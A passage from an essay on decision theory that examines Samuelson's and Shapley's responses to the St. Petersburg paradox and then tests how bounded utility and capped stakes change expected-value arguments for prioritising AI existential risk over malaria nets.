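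Peter might not need the money in advance. Every actual prize is finite, so he could toss the coin first and raise the sum afterwards, or a central bank could give Paul a blank cheque and print whatever he was owed. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called anyone offering the game "a liar", replied that the resulting inflation would make the largest prizes worth much less. If M ducats are in circulation and the bank prints X more for Paul, he holds X/(M + X) of all the money. This share is always less than one, so he can never buy more than everything for sale. Printing money therefore overcomes the problem of scarce resources only in nominal terms, as Neugebauer partly concedes, although he suggests that it largely overcomes the problem.

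The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Jeffrey by defining the prizes in utility instead of money. Peter could connect Paul to Robert Nozick's Experience Machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user wants, so Peter's wealth would no longer limit the prizes. But the machine could supply ever larger prizes only if there were no limit to how good an experience could be for Paul, which again raises the question of whether utility is bounded.

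Other critics have objected that Peter would run out of time, but a time limit lowers the price far less than a credit limit does. At one toss a second, 80 years allow about 2.5 billion tosses, so the game would still be worth more than a billion ducats.

### Samuelson's argument of 1960

Samuelson's own argument, in *The St. Petersburg Paradox as a Divergent Double Limit* (1960), is that nobody would ever sell the game. Paul, the buyer, dislikes risk and will offer only a finite price. Each possible toss adds half a ducat to the expected loss of Peter, the seller, so that loss is infinite and no price Paul would pay can compensate him. Samuelson describes the result as trade at "the equilibrium level of zero intensity".

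Paul cannot pay more than he owns, so he makes a finite offer even if he values every ducat equally. His dislike of risk is therefore not really necessary to the argument. The argument depends much more on Peter, who must be able to pay every prize, intend to do so, and judge the sale by his expected loss or by an even more cautious standard.

This is why the argument does not combine well with finite credit. A Peter who owns 1,024 ducats cannot lose more than that, so his expected loss is only 6 ducats. If he does not mind risk, he will sell the game for 7. A Paul who values every ducat equally and believes Peter is a billionaire will pay up to 16. The limit on Peter's means gives Paul a reason to offer less, but it also removes Samuelson's reason for Peter to refuse. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) overlooks this difference when it credits Samuelson's 1960 paper with the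 proposal to limit the prizes.

If both men dislike risk and agree about Peter's means, they will not trade even when those means are finite, because Paul will pay less than N/2 + 1 ducats and Peter will want more than that. The same is true of any bet between two such people, so it does not explain what is special about this game.

Peter might also care more about what is likely to happen than about his average loss. Neugebauer describes a 1981 simulation by the psychologist Lola Lopes in which 100 businesses each sold the game to a million buyers. A business closed if its balance fell below −$10,000. At $25 a game, only 19 businesses survived. At $100, 90 survived, and the average gain was $55.9 million. Given these results, a seller might accept $100, but buyers who offer two or three dollars would not pay it.

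In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson rejected the rule of choosing whatever will more probably leave a person better off. He showed that someone following it can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. He also warned that a casino can never be certain that a run of luck won't break it; in his words, "Epsilon ain't zero". A small chance of ruin harms Peter, but not necessarily infinitely. If nothing can be worse for him than ruin, his utility has a floor, and some finite price will persuade him to sell, though it may be more than Paul has. Samuelson's argument therefore fails for a Peter who satisfies Arrow's requirement that utility be bounded below.

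### Smaller stakes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand suggested in 1889 that Peter could promise grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen instead of coins. Smaller stakes let him pay for longer runs, but halving them covers only one more toss. Even if he owned every atom in the universe, he could not pay in full after 266 tails.

The "double limit" in Samuelson's title refers to shrinking the stakes while lengthening the game. If the game stops after n tosses, with no prize if no heads has come up, and every prize is multiplied by a small number y, the expected value is ny/2 ducats. If Paul dislikes risk, he will pay less than this, but the difference matters less as the stakes shrink.

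Samuelson explained why in 1963 with a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. They could win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One of them refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson replied that he should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Utility is almost a straight line over a range that small, so any favourable bet becomes attractive.

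The same is true of Paul. As y shrinks towards zero, his price divided by y approaches n/2. If y is small enough, he will pay nearly 10 times the first prize for a game of 20 tosses, and nearly 100 times for a game of 200. This multiple grows without limit as n increases. Peter can keep the largest prize below one ducat by halving y whenever he adds a toss, so nobody needs a large fortune for the multiple to grow.

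Bernoulli's utility shows the effect in a game with no limit on the number of tosses. Suppose Paul has 1,000 ducats.

| First prize | Paul's price, as a multiple of the first prize | Paul's price in ducats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ducat | about 6 | 6 |
| a thousandth of a ducat | about 11 | 0.011 |
| a millionth of a ducat | about 16 | 0.000016 |

When the stakes are small, diminishing utility thus no longer gives Paul a reason to offer a low multiple of the first prize. This is less troubling than the original paradox, because the price in ducats shrinks to almost nothing. But it yields a testable prediction that people who follow Bernoulli's rule will offer a higher multiple when the first prize is smaller. Hayden and Platt's bidders instead offered about the same multiple whatever the first prize.

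The limit n/2 holds only if Paul's utility has no corner at his present wealth, as Samuelson noted in 1963. If Paul counts even the smallest losses twice as heavily as gains, for instance, he will pay a lower multiple, but that multiple will still grow without limit as Peter allows more tosses.

### Samuelson's view in 1977

Samuelson published the no-sale argument seventeen years before his survey, and it is unclear how much importance he still gave it in 1977. Later writers cite the survey mainly on bounded utility. Neugebauer, for example, cites it for the properties utility needs to avoid super-Petersburg games, including a ceiling and a floor. But Neugebauer does not say that Samuelson preferred bounded utility to finite credit or to the no-sale argument, and the passages other writers quote do not settle the matter.

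In his 1963 paper, Samuelson referred readers to his 1960 paper for its finite sequence of tosses, which removes any infinity from the problem, and did not mention the lack of a seller. This is a small hint about what he valued in the earlier paper. He may also have seen no need to rank the answers to the paradox, since a person can believe both that utility is bounded and that nobody would sell the game.

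### Offers that nobody can make

Paul cannot infer from Peter's poverty or reluctance what the game would be worth if someone honestly offered it. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that limiting the prizes changes the game and so leaves the original problem unsolved. In discussing the related proposal to limit the number of tosses, it quotes the philosopher Robert Martin's remark that "refusing to think about the problem is not solving it". The objection applies even more strongly to Samuelson's argument, because Paul could receive a turn at the game as a gift, as in Varma's example, and the price Peter would have demanded would not then help Paul value it.

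Limiting Peter's credit makes the expected value of the coin game finite, but not always a sensible price. A theory of choice is a guide to decisions people can actually face, so arguably it need only deal with offers that can exist. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who rejects expected value solely because it puts an infinite price on the game, but some offers that can exist are nearly as troubling. Suppose that Peter owns 2^40 ducats, about a trillion, and that the prizes start at 1 ducat and quadruple. The game's expected value is about 1.57 million ducats, but if Paul paid that much, he would get his money back only about once in 2,048 games.

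The finite-credit reply helps Bernoulli more. Menger's fifth prize would multiply Paul's fortune by 79 trillion, which no Peter can afford. If only affordable prizes count, Menger's game is no longer an objection to logarithmic utility, and Paul's utility does not need an upper bound.

Shapley (1976), in *Lotteries and Menus*, argued that the question of a ceiling on utility should not depend on the coin game, because the logical challenge to unbounded utility arises just as well when people choose from a menu, without a lottery. In his main example, a game called "Blank Check", Paul can write any finite sum on a cheque. He has no best choice, because a larger sum is always better. However, a ceiling does not remove this difficulty if Paul's utility keeps rising towards it without reaching it. A menu also does not show what Paul should give up for a small chance of a very large prize. That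 question still requires a gamble, and not every gamble has a seller whose fortune limits what is at stake.

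## What the two remedies do to arguments for giving AI risk priority

The risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence is a gamble without a seller. Some philosophers think so many future lives are at stake that lowering the risk even slightly should come before almost any other good cause. The calculations below extend the earlier arithmetic, with a ceiling on utility and a cap on the prize, to this risk. Neither Samuelson, who did not write about AI, nor the philosophers cited here made these calculations.

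### The argument from expected lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), asked how much humanity would lose in an existential catastrophe, one that ends the species or permanently ruins its prospects. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 people have yet to live. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) is then worth 10^8 lives in expectation.

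Bostrom wrote about existential risks in general, including machine intelligence. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill applied the same reasoning to AI. Their argument has four premises.

1. A catastrophe from AI could cost an astronomical number of lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, which allows for settlements in space and for conscious digital minds. Their most restricted estimate, which allows for neither, is 10^14.
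2. Work on the problem makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. They assume a chance of at least 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of the catastrophes. The risk then falls by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
3. Value adds up across lives, so saving twice as many is twice as good, whenever those people live.
4. The better option is the one with the higher expected value.

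On these premises, every $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving a trillion lives under the main estimate, or 100 lives under the restricted one. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives.

The last two premises lead to a view that philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as the view that, for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Aumann thought this consequence was a reason to reject unbounded utility, but Bostrom reasons this way. He supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10^52 lives are possible and concludes that lowering the risk by 10^−20 would be worth far more than saving a billion people.

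The best-known objection is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Bostrom wrote up as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward the next day. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

The argument for giving AI risk priority does not have to rely on fanaticism. Someone can reject the mugger's offer and still accept the argument if the chance of making a difference is large enough.

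### With a ceiling on utility

Suppose the utility of saving x lives is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10^10).

For x well below 10 billion, this is very nearly x/10^10, so utility is almost exactly proportional to the number of lives. But no number of lives has a utility above 1.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save a million lives for certain | 10^6 | about 10^−4 |
| A 10^−15 chance of saving 10^30 lives | 10^15 | at most 10^−15 |
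| A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 8 billion lives | 8 × 10^6 | about 5.5 × 10^−4 |

If lives simply add up, the 10^−15 chance is a billion times better than saving a million people for certain, but with the ceiling it is about a hundred billion times worse. The one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone now alive is better than the sure million in both cases, by a factor of eight without the ceiling and five and a half with it.

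Under this ceiling, nothing can in effect be worth more than 10 billion lives, so both of Bostrom's calculations fail. Saving a million lives for certain is now worth 10,000 times as much as his 10^−8 reduction in risk, and saving a billion for certain is worth about 10^19 times as much as his 10^−20 reduction.

The comparison is much closer in Greaves and MacAskill's version. A billion dollars' worth of nets saves 250,000 lives, with a utility of 2.5 × 10^−5. The same money spent on AI gives a one-in-100,000 chance of saving the whole future, with an expected utility of 10^−5. The nets are therefore two and a half times as good as the AI spending. Without a ceiling, the AI spending was 4,000 times better, even on the restricted estimate. Whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^24 no longer matters, since both are far above the ceiling.

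But this result depends on where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 25 billion instead of 10 billion, the two options are equally good, and with 30 billion, AI spending is better. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold in Cramer's coin game added only five ducats to the price, whereas tripling it here reverses the ranking. The case for bounded utility gives no reason to choose 10 billion over 30 billion.

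### With a limit on the prize

Physical limits might cap the value of the future, as Peter's limited fortune caps what he can pay. The matter, energy and time within reach are finite, so the number of lives at stake is finite too. Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios that range from 10^14 lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way.

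In the coin game, a turn is worth about 24 ducats if the seller has 10^14 ducats and about 76 if the seller has 10^45. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving the whole future is worth 10^9 lives if the future is limited to 10^14 lives, and 10^40 if it is limited to 10^45. The coin game's prizes become less likely as they grow, but the chance that a billion dollars will avert a catastrophe does not depend on how many people would live afterwards. The value of this gamble therefore grows in proportion to the limit, while the value of the coin game grows only with the limit's logarithm.

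Pointing out that a very large future is less likely than a modest one helps only if the probability falls as fast as the number of lives rises. If a future ten times as large were always a tenth as likely, every scenario would contribute equally to the expected number of lives, just as every toss contributes half a ducat. Greaves and MacAskill think the probabilities fall much more slowly. They point out that even a 0.01 per cent chance of biological humans settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total, so the largest scenario tends to contribute far more than the others.

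Shapley's reply to the coin game, that Paul should not believe the offer, works well against the mugger if Pascal's trust falls faster than the promises grow. With AI, nobody is promising the 10^24 lives in return for payment. The estimate comes from astronomy and guesses about technology. It may be wrong, but its size alone does not make it less believable. This kind of doubt fits the second premise better, since people who want money for AI safety often also estimate how much good it will do.

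Samuelson's no-sale argument doesn't apply here, because there is no Peter who could refuse to sell the gamble. If a billion dollars averts a catastrophe, nobody has to hand over 10^24 lives, and the price is what the work costs.

### What a ceiling costs

Only one of the two remedies, the ceiling, has much effect on the argument. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what someone who adopts it has to accept. In the paper's story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade looks like a bargain because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, but after 50,000 trades the chance of any extra life is below one in 10^21.

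Any theory of such choices must have at least one of three faults. If it favours every trade, and betterness is transitive, it also favours the last ticket over the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. A timid theory rejects some trade, however much larger the new prize is. A third kind of theory denies transitivity, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

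A ceiling is a form of timidity. Under the formula above, a person who starts with a million lives saved for certain will accept the first five trades, which bring the prize to 100 billion lives. The utility of that many lives is 0.99995, so the person will refuse the sixth trade, even if it offers 10^30 lives, because no number of additional lives can make up for a 0.1 per cent lower chance of success.

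A ceiling on utility is easy to defend for money, because one person can only use so much. Wilkinson argues that lives are different because an extra life is worth the same however many others there are. The last person rescued has as much to lose as the first. Defenders of a ceiling can reply that utility may reflect an attitude to risk and not just how much lives are worth. That is coherent, but they then have to explain why a sensible attitude to risk would rule out the sixth trade.

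Beckstead and Thomas also show that a ceiling makes decisions depend on people no one can affect. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a distant galaxy holds a trillion happy people. A large project on Earth would create 10^24 happy lives, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. A small project would create 10^12, but only in a different case that is a trillion times less likely. The large project offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. Yet if the ceiling applies to all the happy lives there are, the small project is better, because the large project works only when the trillion people in the other galaxy have already brought total utility close to the ceiling.

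One way out is to apply the ceiling only to the lives that each decision-maker saves. The value of a rescue then depends on how many decision-makers share the work. If one agency saves 100 billion lives, it has a utility of almost exactly 1, but if ten agencies save 10 billion each, each has a utility of 0.63.

A ceiling also does not protect against long shots that involve losses. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states fanaticism for disasters as well as for goods, so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Human extinction can count as a missing gain, and a ceiling limits how large that gain can be. But Greaves and MacAskill also worry about futures in which a hostile AI system or a dictator's AI successor rules an enormous population. If those lives are miserable, they count as negative numbers in the formula, and its value then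 falls without limit. A 10^−15 chance of a trillion miserable lives has an expected utility of about −3 × 10^28, so avoiding that chance would matter more than any rescue. Arrow's floor would prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to believe than a ceiling, because further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

Being fairly confident that utility has a ceiling is not enough either. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people treat doubts about values as expected utility theory treats other doubts, their overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities they think might be correct, and the sum is unbounded if any part of it is. If the simple sum of lives, x/10^10, gets a weight of only one millionth beside the bounded formula, the 10^−15 chance of saving 10^30 lives has an expected utility of about 0.1. It then beats saving a million lives for certain again,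 by a thousand to one. Beckstead and Thomas note that this may be a reason to reject that way of handling moral doubt.

Wilkinson concludes that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. He adds that intuitions about small chances deserve little trust, since people often treat even a 1 per cent risk as zero. But fanaticism would be a poor reason to give AI risk priority. In a case he calls Dyson's Wager, a donor can give $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. A fanatic should fund it, however small the chance, and by the same reasoning should prefer it to AI safety work that can save only finitely many lives. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that the conflict may be mild in practice, because a civilisation that survives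 and flourishes is also best placed to find infinite value if there is any. Even so, the fanatic's main reason for preventing an AI catastrophe would be the remote possibility of infinite value, and the 10^24 lives would hardly matter.

### How small the probabilities are

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, but they doubt that a society's decision involves it. People wear seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million, and nobody considers that fanatical. A one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe is ten times as large.

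That figure also rests on a deliberately low estimate of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers had a median of 5 per cent. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent were fairly typical for existential risks of all kinds this century. These estimates are dated, since AI has changed greatly, but they show that the argument may have little need for astronomical stakes. If the risk is 5 per cent and a billion dollars removes 1 per cent of it, the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 2,000. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that saves 4 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later, while the nets save 250,000. With the ceiling at 10 billion, AI work is still worth eleven times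 as much as the nets.

The break-even point is more useful than any particular estimate of the risk. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, keep the ceiling, and again assume that a billion dollars averts 1 per cent of catastrophes, AI spending beats the nets when the risk is above about 0.45 per cent. The assumption about what the money achieves is now the weakest part of the argument. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports it, and if the true figure is a hundredth of theirs, the risk would have to be above 45 per cent for AI spending to beat the nets.

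One donor's effect is tiny even if the risk is large. At Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, a gift of $10,000 changes the risk by one in ten billion, and they concede that fanaticism may be a problem at this scale. Under a ceiling, the size of the gift doesn't affect the ranking. Spending the $10,000 on nets saves only two and a half lives, but nets still come out ahead by two and a half to one, the same ratio as when a government spends a billion. Under a rule that ignores small chances, like Nicolaus Bernoulli's, the size can matter. Gifts from 100,000 separate donors could each count as worthless, while a government grant of the same total could be judged worthwhile.

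The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that authors have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. One example he gives is Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives. One reason to think this too high is that Bostrom assumes humanity will survive for a billion years if it avoids a catastrophe now. If every later century carries a 20 per cent existential risk, humanity can expect only about five more centuries. With a billion people in each, that makes 5 billion future lives instead of 10^16.

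Pessimism about risk can therefore weaken the case for reducing it. Lowering the present risk by one in 100,000 would save 50,000 of those future lives in expectation, along with 80,000 of the people now alive. The total of 130,000 is about half of what the nets save, so the nets are the better choice even if utility has no ceiling. If the risk instead falls to one in a million per century once the present danger has passed, about 10^15 people can expect to live. The same reduction would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, making AI work the better choice by far unless utility has a ceiling.
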